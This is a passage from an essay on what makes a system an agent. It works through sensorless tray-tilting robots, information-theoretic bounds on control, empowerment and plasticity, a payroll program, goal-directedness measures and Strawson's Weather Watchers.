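Squeezing alone can leave a part in either of two orientations 180° apart, because the gripper is symmetrical. Goldberg removed this ambiguity by letting one jaw push the part for some distance before the other closed. He tested the pushing plans on real robots at two universities, using a four-sided part that needed four actions and a house-shaped part that needed three. The parts behaved as predicted "in almost all trials". Occasionally a part failed to settle during the push, perhaps because the push was too short or because he had miscalculated the part's centre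 of mass. In *Mechanical Parts Orienting* (1993), Erdmann, Mason and Vanecek extended tilting to three-dimensional parts that tumble from face to face on a table.

In all this work, the robot lacks sensors but a person or program has modelled the part. Even the model may be unnecessary. *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences* (2018) describes an experiment in which a robot repeated the same randomly chosen series of tilts many times, while the experimenters recorded where the object lay after each tilt. *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation* (Mannam, 2019) reports that under some circumstances a long enough random series brings the object towards one final pose, in simulation and on real robots. People may be able to predict that pose after observing a few runs, but because nobody chose it, it would match the pose they wanted only by luck.

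### How much a sensor can add

Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much a controller can gain by measuring. They express uncertainty as entropy. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Eight equally likely states have an entropy of three bits, as in the vacuum world. Let ΔH be the entropy before the controller acts minus the entropy afterwards. The information the controller has gathered is the mutual information I(X; C), the number of bits by which knowing the controller's state C reduces uncertainty about the system's state X. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

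ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

A closed-loop controller can therefore remove at most as much entropy as the best open-loop controller, plus one bit for each bit of information it gathers. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an online exposition of the theorem, specifies that the open-loop term is the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution. This matters because a controller that has taken its reading is in the same position as a blind controller that starts with the remaining uncertainty, which is H(X) − I(X; C) on average. It can then remove at most ΔH_open more.

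The simplest case is a system with one unknown bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can only keep the bit or flip it. Without a sensor, the controller can keep the bit, flip it or toss a coin to decide, and the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best open-loop reduction in uncertainty is therefore zero. A controller that can read the bit flips it when it is 1 and keeps it when it is 0, so the result is always 0. It has gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of uncertainty, which is the most the bound allows.

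A poor sensor helps less. If the reading is right three times in four, it carries about 0.19 bits of information. A controller that always acts on the reading ends with a 0 three times in four, which leaves about 0.81 bits of entropy, so the entropy removed again exactly equals the information the reading carries.

If the controller also has a third action, "reset", which turns both 0 and 1 into 0, it can choose "reset" every time and remove the whole bit of entropy without a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd point out that their keep-or-flip controller needs information only because its actions never merge two states into one. They call actions that do merge states dissipative. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy that these actions remove from the system must reappear in the controller or its surroundings.

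The tray resembles the case with "reset". A tilt sends many starting orientations to the same final one, as a squeeze does with the 113° range for the rectangle. The object comes to rest because friction and collisions turn its energy into heat, which also removes the differences between starting positions. An object that slid without friction and bounced without losing energy would never settle, so tilting could not orient it this way. In the vacuum world, Right resets the cleaner's position and Suck resets the square beneath it. Suppose the engineers replaced Left and Right with a single action, Switch, which moves the cleaner to the other square. The plan Switch, Suck, Switch, Suck would still clean both squares, but the cleaner could end up on either one. Switch only flips its position, so no blind plan could remove that uncertainty.

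*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it. The headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse, which lets them remove more noise while letting sounds such as voices through. Although earplugs work blindly, Touchette and Lloyd show that a blind controller cannot reduce uncertainty at all in a chaotic system where every available action spreads nearby states further apart. A controller with a sensor must gather at least as many bits at each step as the spreading adds.

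### Success across many environments

In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd restate the bound as the least information a controller must have gathered to achieve a given result. So if a system removes more uncertainty than any blind controller could, it must have measured something.

The Dovetail research group, which studies what makes AI systems potentially dangerous, makes a similar but more ambitious inference in *Agent*. The inference is about systems that would push the world towards states they rank highly in any of a wide variety of environments. The same series of actions could improve matters in one environment and make them worse in another, so a system that succeeds reliably in both must be using information about which one it is in. Dovetail concludes that such a system must have input channels and some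 kind of model of its environment. The group's account of an agent includes both of these, along with a boundary, a representation of values and a mechanism for choosing actions.

We can give the vacuum cleaner two buttons, P and Q, in place of Suck. In some houses P cleans the square and Q dirties it, and in others Q cleans it and P dirties it. The state of a square depends on the last button pressed there, so any fixed plan that leaves it clean in one kind of house leaves it dirty in the other. A cleaner with a dirt sensor can press P, check the square and press Q if it finds dirt. A blind cleaner has the same limitation as the controller without "reset", because the unknown wiring is a single bit and choosing between the buttons can only keep or flip its effect.

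Dovetail's argument needs environments in which the same actions have opposite effects. The wrench's possible starting positions don't provide these, because the same tilts help wherever it starts. The tray robot is therefore not a counterexample, even if each of the infinitely many positions counts as a different environment and the robot succeeds in all of them without gathering any information. Such opposite effects can arise when something other than the starting position changes. A plan for a rectangle may leave a triangle in an unknown orientation. Conditions can also change with the same part. *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences* reports that the object and tray wear down after hundreds of tilts, which alters the friction between them. A fixed plan has some margin for such changes, like the 11° for the rectangle, but cannot respond once they exceed it.

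So the robot does not refute the argument, but it shows how much the argument depends on the choice of environments. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sets the argument up more formally and gives a similar warning. If the only environments are mazes without loops, a policy of keeping to the left wall always reaches the end, though it is not especially agent-like. The class of environments must be diverse enough that such policies fail.

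The wall-follower also shows that a process can gather information without having a model, since it has to sense the wall but needs no map. A look-up table with an entry for every possible series of observations could also succeed in many environments without modelling any of them. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes to exclude such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, because the number of rows in a table grows exponentially with the number of steps. With one yes-or-no observation per step, twenty steps produce about a million possible series. It is an open question whether every short, successful policy must contain a model. The note offers no theorem, or even an exact conjecture, and invites a disproof as much as a proof.

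Goldberg's method handles many different parts by gathering information about each one. Somebody types a list of the part's corners into the planner before the gripper moves, much as a clock's maker builds in what the clock will need. The gripper alone succeeds only with the part its plan was made for. A system that includes the planner and its keyboard can succeed with any flat polygonal part, but that system has an input.

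### Whether the robot is an agent

The tray robot has an effect without return, as the introduction called it. If someone took the wrench away halfway through, the arm would keep tilting the empty tray, like the dung beetle that has lost its ball. Yet after a successful run, the planner's belief state contains only the wrench's actual orientation. The belief is correct because tilting the tray moved the wrench into that orientation, not because the robot perceived it.

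Textbooks call such systems agents. *Search with uncertainty* defines a sensorless problem as one in which "the agent has no sensors", even though Russell and Norvig's own definition mentions perceiving through sensors. *Acting with Reasoning*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, allows that a model may be so good that "the agent can ignore its percepts". It says this requires a model of both the state of the world and how the world changes. The tray planner needs less, because it has to know how objects slide but not where this one is. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) uses the word "agent" for a radar antenna that has a sensor but repeats the same sweep whatever echoes it receives.

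Stricter accounts exclude the tray robot for different reasons. It fails Franklin and Graesser's feedback requirement because it senses nothing. Without observations, it also has zero empowerment, which measures only a system's influence on what it later observes. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that the robot has no norms of its own, because it makes no difference to the arm which way the wrench ends up. A camera would meet the objection about sensing but not the one about norms.

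Structural definitions classify the planner and the arm differently. The planner has a model of sliding, a goal and a search procedure for choosing actions, which is most of what Dovetail requires, while the arm has a list of angles. Suppose a second arm had a randomly drawn list that happened to be identical. Both arms would leave the wrench in the same corner, but only the first arm's list would come from something that modelled the wrench or aimed at that corner. An observer who knew only what happened in the tray could not tell which arm had a planner behind it. The robot can therefore change its environment without being able to perceive it, and its power to do so does not settle whether it is an agent.

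## A payroll program, whose output does not come back to it

A payroll program reads how many hours each employee has worked, multiplies them by the employee's rate, subtracts tax and sends out the payments. Unlike the robot with the tray, it has an input that determines what it does. It also changes the world, because people live on the money. Franklin and Graesser nevertheless deny that it is an agent. They collect ten definitions by other researchers and ask whether a payroll program would meet several of them. IBM's definition, for example, asked for "some degree of independence or autonomy", and they wonder whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month would have enough.

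### Franklin and Graesser's six requirements

Their own definition of an autonomous agent has six parts. The system must be part of an environment, sense it, act on it, do so over time, pursue its own agenda, and act in a way that affects what it senses later.

The first three requirements exclude very little. Franklin and Graesser allow that a payroll program senses the world through its input and acts on it through its output. They also accept goals "designed in by some other agent", so getting the staff paid can be the program's agenda even though it came from the programmers. Barandiaran and colleagues would not accept this, because they require a norm that comes from the system itself.

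The program fails the requirement to act over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. It isn't clear how much this should count against it. Franklin and Graesser mention the sea squirt, an animal that acts during only part of its life. Adding a timer to start the program every month would make it about as continuous as an alarm clock, but that seems too easy a way to become an agent, so the last requirement matters more.

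The program fails this requirement because its output would not "normally" affect what it senses later. Next month's input is the hours that people work next month, which the program's payments do not decide. In the introduction's terms, it has an effect without return. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, which are easy to find. Many payroll programs keep a running total of the tax they have deducted since the start of the year and read it back to calculate the next deduction. This is only memory if the file with the total belongs to the program, but if the file belongs to the environment, the program's output comes back to it every month. Franklin and Graesser claim that most ordinary programs fail one or both requirements however far one stretches the environment, but whether this kind of payroll program fails this one depends on where one draws the boundary between program and environment.

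They explain the last requirement by saying that an agent's current actions may affect its later sensing, "that is", the actions affect its environment. This treats affecting the environment and affecting later sensing as the same thing. The payroll program affects its environment every month, because the staff have money they would otherwise lack, but what it senses later does not have to change as a result.

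Their discussion also includes a requirement that they leave out of the definition. They say an agent must not need another entity to supply its input or to interpret and use its output. This would exclude a payroll program, which needs a clerk to enter its input and a bank to use its output. Read strictly, the requirement would also exclude a diplomat who works through an interpreter.

### Two spell checkers

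Franklin and Graesser contrast two spell checkers. The first runs when a user finishes a letter and asks for a check. It lists the doubtful words and stops. They say it is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. The second checks the text as the user types and corrects mistakes immediately, and they say it "might well be an agent". If it changes "teh" to "the", that correction becomes part of the text it reads next.

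Both programs could use the same dictionary and the same rule for choosing a correction. One of them is an agent because of how somebody has connected that rule to the text. Complexity doesn't matter either. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat, with one or two senses and a single action, meets all their requirements, while a payroll program may contain thousands of rules about tax and pensions and still fail to meet them.

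The spell checkers differ more clearly in continuity than in feedback. If a user accepts the first program's corrections and runs it again, the program receives a text that its own earlier output has altered. The difference in feedback is that the first program's output returns to it only if a person brings it back.

### Empowerment

If feedback can be more or less reliable, it would help to measure it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat a system's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest number of bits that the reading can carry about the actions. If A stands for the actions and O for the later observation,

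empowerment = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A).

H(O) is the uncertainty about the observation before one knows the actions, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, because empowerment measures what the system could do rather than what it does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to taking out a robot's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left.

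Empowerment was proposed as a guide to behaviour, not as a definition of an agent. The hypothesis was that an animal with no more pressing goal does well to seek places where it has many options and can perceive their results.

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the system can bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), illustrates this with a maze. A creature that senses its own location can stay where it is or step in one of four directions. In the open, it can end up in any of five locations, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the steps, so it can end up in only three locations and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. If walls surround it, all five actions leave it in the same place and its empowerment is zero.

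Noise lowers the figure. Suppose that a machine can turn a lamp on or off, and that its light sensor gives the wrong reading one time in ten. If the machine turns the lamp on half the time, the reading is equally likely to be "light" or "dark", so H(O) is one bit. Someone who knows what the machine did is still uncertain about the reading, by

H(O | A) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

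The difference is about 0.53 bits. No other way of choosing actions would give more, because the noise removes 0.47 bits whichever action the machine takes, and favouring one action would make the reading easier to guess and so reduce H(O). LibreTexts' *Example- Symmetric Binary Channel* describes the same calculation as the information put in minus the information lost. If the sensor were wrong half the time, the whole bit would be lost.

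If an employee works 160 hours in seven months out of ten and 150 hours in the rest, whatever the payroll program has paid, the uncertainty about next month's hours is about 0.88 bits. Learning what the program paid last month doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the difference is zero. The difference is zero however the payments are chosen, so its maximum is also zero.

### Plasticity

The payroll program lacks influence in one direction only. To measure the other, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity, which is how much a system's observations influence its actions. Ordinary mutual information will not do for this, because it is the same in both directions. It would show that a system's observations and actions were connected without showing which had influenced which. They therefore build on directed information, an older measure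 that respects the order of events. Over n steps, with each observation coming before the corresponding action, it is

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to n.

Each term is how much the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. A system's plasticity is the largest value of this sum across a given set of environments. If the set contains only one environment, plasticity is the sum's value there. Abel and colleagues also generalise the sum so that the observations and actions can come from different periods. For example, one could measure how much March's timesheets influenced June's payments.

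Plasticity is above zero exactly when, at some step, the observations reduce the uncertainty about what the system will do. It is zero for every open-loop system, including one, such as a clock, whose actions depend only on how many steps have passed. The payroll program's plasticity is above zero. For the employee above, the hours determine the pay, so each payment carries 0.88 bits of information about the hours.

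An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. This follows from how Abel and colleagues define the two. An agent is any rule, possibly a random one, that takes the history of signals and gives the next action, and an environment is any rule that takes the history and gives the next observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns each definition into the other. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player's actions are the other's observations, so Bob's influence over Alice is the same quantity as Alice's openness to influence by Bob. Similarly, the employee has 0.88 bits of influence over each payment, and the program has no empowerment because the employee's hours have no plasticity towards it.

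Abel and colleagues also prove that the two quantities limit each other. Over the same period, the influence of actions on observations and the influence of observations on actions add up to the total mutual information between the two sequences. That total cannot exceed the uncertainty of either sequence. For n actions and n observations,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × log₂ k,

where k is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. A system with two actions and two observations has at most ten bits to divide between them over ten steps. Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and the lamp changes at random, so the mouse can learn a good deal from it and control nothing. In the last room the lever controls the lamp completely, so the lamp has nothing to tell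 the mouse. The rooms between range from one extreme to the other. The limit applies only within a single period, so a mouse that walks up and down the corridor can have a good deal of each at different times.

### Whether an agent needs both

Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero, but they leave a full analysis for later work. On this proposal, neither the clock nor the payroll program is an agent, because the clock has no plasticity and the payroll program has no empowerment.

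Their own results make the "if" half hard to accept. The mirror result implies that whenever a system's plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, so are its environment's. So if a thermostat is an agent with respect to a room, the room is also an agent with respect to the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions of individuality and asymmetry could distinguish the thermostat from the room, but then plasticity and empowerment would be only part of what makes something an agent.

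The "only if" half also has a difficulty, because Abel and colleagues show that every system in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity. Suppose a robot with a camera is in a maze whose walls never move. Its past moves determine what it sees at each step, so the pictures add no information about its next move beyond what the past moves already give. The robot therefore has zero plasticity and does not count as an agent, even though it steers by its camera. Abel and colleagues reply that the result "may appear puzzling at first" but that such an environment could not have been otherwise, so there is nothing for the system to respond to. They also suggest measuring how observations influence a system's memory instead of its actions. A robot that remembers only its last five observations cannot work out everything that its past moves imply, so the maze can still seem random to it.

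### Changing the world without observing it

The robot with the tray has zero plasticity as well as zero empowerment, even though moving objects is all it does. (Strictly, Abel and colleagues' definitions require at least two possible observations, so the robot has to count as having a sensor that is stuck on one of them.)

We can measure the robot's influence on the wrench instead. Suppose the tray is square and one series of tilts always brings the wrench to the near left corner. Rotating the direction of every tilt by a quarter-turn brings the wrench to the next corner, so the robot has one plan for each of the four corners. Its actions can therefore carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits about where the wrench ends up, but none about what the robot will observe.

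Klyubin and colleagues knew that measuring at the sensor leaves such influence out. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly, this control does not count towards the patient's empowerment. They wanted a quantity that a system could work out from its own sensors and actuators, without a "god's eye view" of the world. Leaving out unperceived effects makes sense for a guide to behaviour, since nobody can base decisions on effects they never notice. It is less clear why perceiving the effects should settle whether something is an agent.

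A process's influence can also come back to it only in part. For a 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a creature on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre. At each step it could stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring squares. Its sensor covered up to twenty nearby points and indicated which had the strongest signal. An evolutionary search looked for the set of points that gave the creature the most empowerment over four steps. The creature could reach 41 squares in four steps, so its influence on its own position was log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits, wherever it started. Ten squares from the source, the best sensor registered 4.3 bits of this. Twenty squares across and twenty up from the source, where the sensor showed little more than the source's direction, it registered only 2.8 bits.

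Recent work treats where to measure a system's influence as a choice. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a matrix selects which parts of the future state the system senses, and a matrix that selects everything measures influence over the whole state. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to make a difference to "outside futures". By that standard, the payroll program and the tray robot can both qualify. To avoid confusing motion with control, the paper gives a system with only one available action a score of zero, however much it moves. The tray robot passes if we count every tilt its motors could make, but fails if we count only the list its planner supplied.

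The table adds a sprinkler that runs on a timer. Its moisture probe records the state of the soil but is not connected to the valve.

| System | Do its observations affect its actions? | Can its actions affect its observations? | Can its actions affect the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | yes | no | yes |
| Tray robot | no | no | yes |
| Sprinkler that ignores its probe | no | yes | yes |
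| Spell checker that corrects as the user types | yes | yes | yes |

Abel and colleagues' proposal accepts only the spell checker. A definition that asks only for an effect on the world accepts all four.

### Pay affects the hours that people work

One objection to the verdict on the payroll program is that pay eventually affects hours, because underpaid staff may refuse overtime or leave. Suppose that staff cut their hours nine times out of ten in the month after the program underpays them, and one time out of ten in the month after it pays them correctly. The program's choice then influences the next month's timesheets just as the machine's choice influenced its light sensor, and the program's empowerment is about 0.53 bits. Its empowerment is zero on the day after payday, before any new timesheets have arrived.

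Franklin and Graesser say only that an agent affects what it senses "in the future", without saying how far ahead. The measures make the time span explicit. *Keep Your Options Open* points out that empowerment detects only what the actions can reach within the chosen number of steps, and Abel and colleagues attach a period to every value of both quantities. One reply to the objection is therefore to accept that the program is not an agent over a day but is one over a year, during which hours and pay affect each other. Franklin and Graesser already hold that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment, and could add that it is one only with respect to some time span. But hardly anyone who calls a payroll program a mere program means that this is true only over a short time span.

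Another reply is that the program would never underpay anyone, because its rule allows only one payment for any given number of hours. The 0.53 bits come from counting outputs that it could send but won't. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, which counts those outputs, from actual empowerment, which counts only what the program's own rule allows. The program's actual empowerment is zero over any period, but so is that of every other deterministic system. If an environment is deterministic, the agent in it has no plasticity, and by the mirror result a deterministic agent has no empowerment. A thermostat that follows a fixed rule would therefore no longer qualify as an agent, although Franklin and Graesser count it as one.

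A better reply relies on purpose. Franklin and Graesser say that an agent acts "so as to" affect what it senses later, which can mean that the influence has to serve the agent's agenda. A thermostat switches on the heater so that its reading will rise. The payroll program does not pay people so that they will work longer hours, and it would use the same formula if pay made them work fewer, so it would also fail Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists a similar requirement, "feedback with revision", among five elements that every agent must have. A system that lacks any one of them may still react, execute or optimise, but is not an agent. A program that raised the overtime rate whenever too few people took the late shift, and lowered it when too many did, would come much closer to being an agent.

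On this reply, the payroll program is not an agent over either a day or a year. But the reply makes agency depend on what the feedback is for, so a program no longer qualifies just because its effects return to it.

### Someone who writes a will

The opposite objection is that the feedback requirement excludes too much. A woman writes a will that leaves her house to one of eight relatives, and tells nobody. It takes effect only after she dies. Her choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about who will own the house, but none about anything she will observe. Yet writing a will is a highly deliberate action.

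Franklin and Graesser can answer that their requirement applies to systems, not single actions. The woman has spent her life acting and seeing the results, and even as she writes she watches the words appear on the page. An agent may do some things whose effects never return to it, as long as the effects of other actions do. Empowerment leads to the same answer because it measures what she could do, and she could ring up one of the relatives and hear the reply. Salge and colleagues say that, from the perspective of empowerment, losing all of it is equivalent to death, but she still has some when she signs.

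The answer is harder to defend if she loses all sensation shortly before she makes the will but can still dictate it. From then on, nothing she does can affect what she perceives, so her empowerment is zero. Her plasticity may still be above zero over a long enough period, because Abel and colleagues' measure can compare observations from one period with actions from another, and which relative she names may depend on who visited her ten years ago. Like the payroll program, she then acts on what she has observed and affects the world, but none of those effects come back to her.

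One could accept that the woman is no longer an agent, but then it is hard to say who is making the will. One could also drop the feedback requirement and measure influence on the world, as *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* does. The woman would then count as an agent again, but so would the payroll program. Both have zero influence when it is measured at the sensor and more than zero when it is measured in the world, so neither measurement classifies them the way most people would want.

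We can tell them apart only by looking at what produces the output. The woman expects her words to give the house to a particular person, and would have named somebody else if she had learned that this person meant to knock it down. *Active Inference* distinguishes the control a system has from the control it believes it has, which we calculate from the system's expectations about what its actions will do. If we apply that calculation to what happens to the house instead of to later observations, the woman believes she has three bits of control. The payroll program has no expectations about what happens to the money, so it has no believed control to calculate.

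## A reasoner with no way to act

The woman who dictated her will could still speak. If she lost her speech too, she could go on deciding which relative should have the house, but nobody would learn what she had decided. A machine can be in a similar position. Suppose a program controls the vents in a greenhouse. It reads the thermometers, has a model of how the vents affect the temperature, prefers temperatures close to 20°C, and every minute picks the vent setting from which it expects the best result. If the cable to the vents breaks, the program still picks a setting every minute, but the vents no longer move. It has goals, a model of the world and a method of choosing, but nothing in the greenhouse depends on what it chooses.

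### The isolated maximiser and the robot in the dark

The Dovetail group would still call this program an agent. In *Unsuccessful agents*, the group argues that agents are a kind of structure, so an agent can be in a place where it cannot achieve anything. Their example is a utility maximiser, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest expected score. Dovetail counts a working maximiser as an agent even if it has no input or output, and wants formal definitions to detect it. The group recognises that some researchers define agents purely by their behaviour and would find the phrase "unsuccessful agent" contradictory.

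Dovetail lists three other ways for an agent to be unsuccessful. It may observe and act a good deal but be unable to observe what its values concern. Its surroundings may be too complicated for any model it can form. Or an adversary may work out what it wants and do the opposite. These cases are easier to accept as agents than a completely isolated reasoner is. A chess player who loses every game to a stronger opponent is still playing chess, and her moves affect how each game goes. The isolated maximiser doesn't lose in this sense, because its choices make no difference to the world.

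Franklin and Graesser disagree with Dovetail, because they make agency depend on the environment. They say a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. This robot is the reverse of the greenhouse program, since its motors work but its camera shows nothing. They don't say which of their requirements it fails. Sensing and feedback are the most likely, because the camera shows black wherever the robot drives. However, if the door is open and the corridor outside is lit, driving could change what the robot sees, so whether it is an agent might depend on whether the door is open or locked.

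Franklin and Graesser interpret Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" to mean that there must exist some environment in which the system is an agent. The robot meets this weaker condition because it would be an agent with the lights on. The greenhouse program meets it too, if we count the cable as part of its environment. So the disagreement is only about whether to call such systems agents while they lack such an environment. If agency depends on the current environment, a robot under a faulty lamp may stop being an agent whenever the lamp goes out. If it doesn't, a maximiser sealed in concrete is an agent for as long as its battery lasts, even though nobody outside could tell.

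Dovetail's conjecture that agent-like behaviour points to agent-like structure does not help decide whether a reasoner with no way to act is an agent. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, if the conjecture is true, a system's successes put a lower limit on how agent-like it is inside, but nothing follows from its failures. A system that achieves nothing may lack the structure, or it may have the structure but no connection to anything it could act on.

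### A measure that requires influence

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a behavioural measure that gives the greenhouse program a score of zero for its effect on the temperature. They start from Dennett's intentional stance. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which of them contains cheese, and goes towards the cheese eight times in ten. The calculation has four steps:

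1. Choose a utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This produces a family of model mice. One always goes to the cheese, one always avoids it, one moves at random, and the rest lie in between.
3. Find the model mouse that best predicts the real one.
4. Measure how much better it predicts than the random mouse does.

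For a single decision, the probability that a model mouse goes in direction d when the cheese is in position s is

P(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]), summed over both directions d′.

E[U | d, s] is the average utility of going that way, and β says how strongly the mouse favours the better direction. With β = 0 it moves at random. With β = ln 2, or about 0.69, it goes to the cheese eight times in ten, so this is the model that best predicts the real mouse. Someone who expects a random mouse has one bit of uncertainty about each move. Someone who uses the better model has

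−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores one bit, the most possible for a choice between two directions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores one bit, because the measure asks only how well the goal predicts the behaviour. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they give 0.19 for the first mouse and 0.69 for the perfect one.)

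Suppose the mouse is on a treadmill and an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether it gets the cheese. The mouse still turns towards the cheese eight times in ten, but every policy now has the same average utility. Step 2 therefore produces only one model mouse, the random one, and the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever a system's decisions cannot affect anything the utility depends on, so, in their words, a system "can never be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect".

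The score stays constant as the mouse's influence weakens, until no influence is left. Suppose the mouse is on ice and goes where it intends with probability p. Going towards the cheese then has an average utility of 2p − 1, and going away has 1 − 2p. These values get closer together as p falls towards 0.5, but a larger β exactly makes up for this, so the family of model mice stays the same. The mouse scores 0.28 bits whether its steering works every time or 501 times in a thousand. At p = 0.5 the score drops to zero, whereas empowerment would have shrunk gradually.

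It is hard to believe that the mouse had a goal at 501 and lost it at 500. MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure more cautiously when they discuss its limits, as the *evidence* about goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and add that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. On this reading, the zero means that the temperature provides no evidence of a goal in the greenhouse program, which may still have one.

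Adding the program's own commands and thermometer readings to the variables doesn't help. The program would then get the highest possible score, but so would every other program that follows a fixed rule, including one that opens the vents wider as the greenhouse gets colder. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that methods that examine a system's mechanism might do better, although they consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

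As long as the program's model includes a working cable, the model predicts different results for different settings, so the program ranks them. Suppose the program notices that the vents never move and concludes that the cable is dead. Its model now predicts the same temperature for every setting, so they all tie. The program still prefers 20°C, but has no reason to choose one setting over another. Even a slight chance that the cable works would restore the old ranking. So an isolated maximiser has a reason to prefer one action to another only while it is mistaken or unsure about its isolation. Dovetail could reply that the algorithm is the same in both cases and that a tie is one of its possible results.

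### The Weather Watchers

A being that knows it can do nothing may still want things. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a race of such beings, the Weather Watchers, who live rooted to the ground and are deeply interested in the weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but no bodily means of behaving and no disposition to behave. Strawson used them to argue against the view that wanting something is being disposed to act to get it, which is wrong if the Weather Watchers could exist.

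The story fits Strawson's definition of a mental being as one that has experiences, or that currently has all the equipment for having them. The definition does not mention behaviour, and he acknowledges that it rests on intuition rather than argument. He contrasts mental beings with machines that sort circles from squares, the simplest of which is two holes of different shapes. These machines do something in the world but, he assumes, experience nothing.

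Having a mind and being an agent therefore seem to be separate. A thermostat is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, although it presumably has no experiences, and a Weather Watcher has experiences but never acts.

One reply to Strawson is that the Weather Watchers are disposed to act but lack the opportunity. If someone gave one of them arms and a lever that parted the clouds, it would pull the lever. Strawson's answer, as Milligan (2007) presents it in *Whimsical Desires*, is that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Without this rule, a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone first assembled it into an opera-lover.

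Milligan adds his own rule that the triggering conditions cannot include changes in what someone thinks desirable, or in which acts they think would bring it about. Otherwise we could say that Gandhi had a disposition to murder, because he would have tried to kill people if he had come to believe that he should. A being that would pull a lever only after learning what levers do has, at most, a disposition to acquire a disposition. Milligan cites Michael Smith's 1998 reply to Strawson for the view that this distinction is a quibble, but answers that it matters in ethics, because having a murderous disposition is much worse than being capable of acquiring one.

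Someone might also say that the Weather Watchers have only idle wishes, not real desires. Milligan defends desires that can't be acted on with the example of a man who sincerely wants his friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet to be right, for his friend's sake, though he can do nothing to make it right. The example shows that a person can have *some* desires without being disposed to act on them, but not that a creature could have only such desires. The man cares about the theory because of a friendship in which he presumably does a great deal.

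Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson's story succeeds against the view that wanting is a disposition to act. He finds much less argument for Strawson's further claim that wanting is intimately connected with pleasant and unpleasant experience.

Even if the story succeeds completely, it is about minds, not agency. Strawson's rule assumes that the Weather Watchers are not agents, since giving arms to something that was already an agent would not turn it into one. We therefore cannot use the rule to determine which beings are agents, because we have to know that before we can apply it. A structural definition might also exclude the Weather Watchers, because although they have a model of the weather and preferences about it, they have nothing to decide if they know they cannot affect it.

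### Deciding and directing attention

Perhaps Weather Watchers act in their thoughts. Milligan notes that the "action" that concerns Strawson is overt public behaviour, as opposed to the kind involved in mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher that counts the sunny days since spring does something it could have left undone, even though nobody could see it.

In 2003 Strawson argued that relatively few mental events are actions. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, explains that Strawson excludes the results of thinking, including decisions, judgements and creative ideas, because we do not intentionally control them. Strawson does count volition and a kind of preparation in which we set our minds to receive thoughts. A Weather Watcher may therefore be acting when it turns its attention from the clouds to the wind, but its conclusion that rain is coming is not an action.

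It is hard to see how the woman with the house could intentionally control which relative she decides on, even though deciding might seem the clearest case of acting in the mind. If she set out to decide in favour of her niece, she would already have made the decision. She can, however, choose to think about the will now rather than after lunch. If Strawson is right, a reasoner with no output is more likely to be acting when it directs its attention than when it makes up its mind.

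A chess program whose screen has failed can still choose a line of play to examine, get a result, and use it to choose the next line. If we draw the boundary around the part of the program that chooses, the rest of the program's memory is its environment, and its choices affect what it receives later. That part would meet even a strict feedback requirement without any connection to a chessboard.

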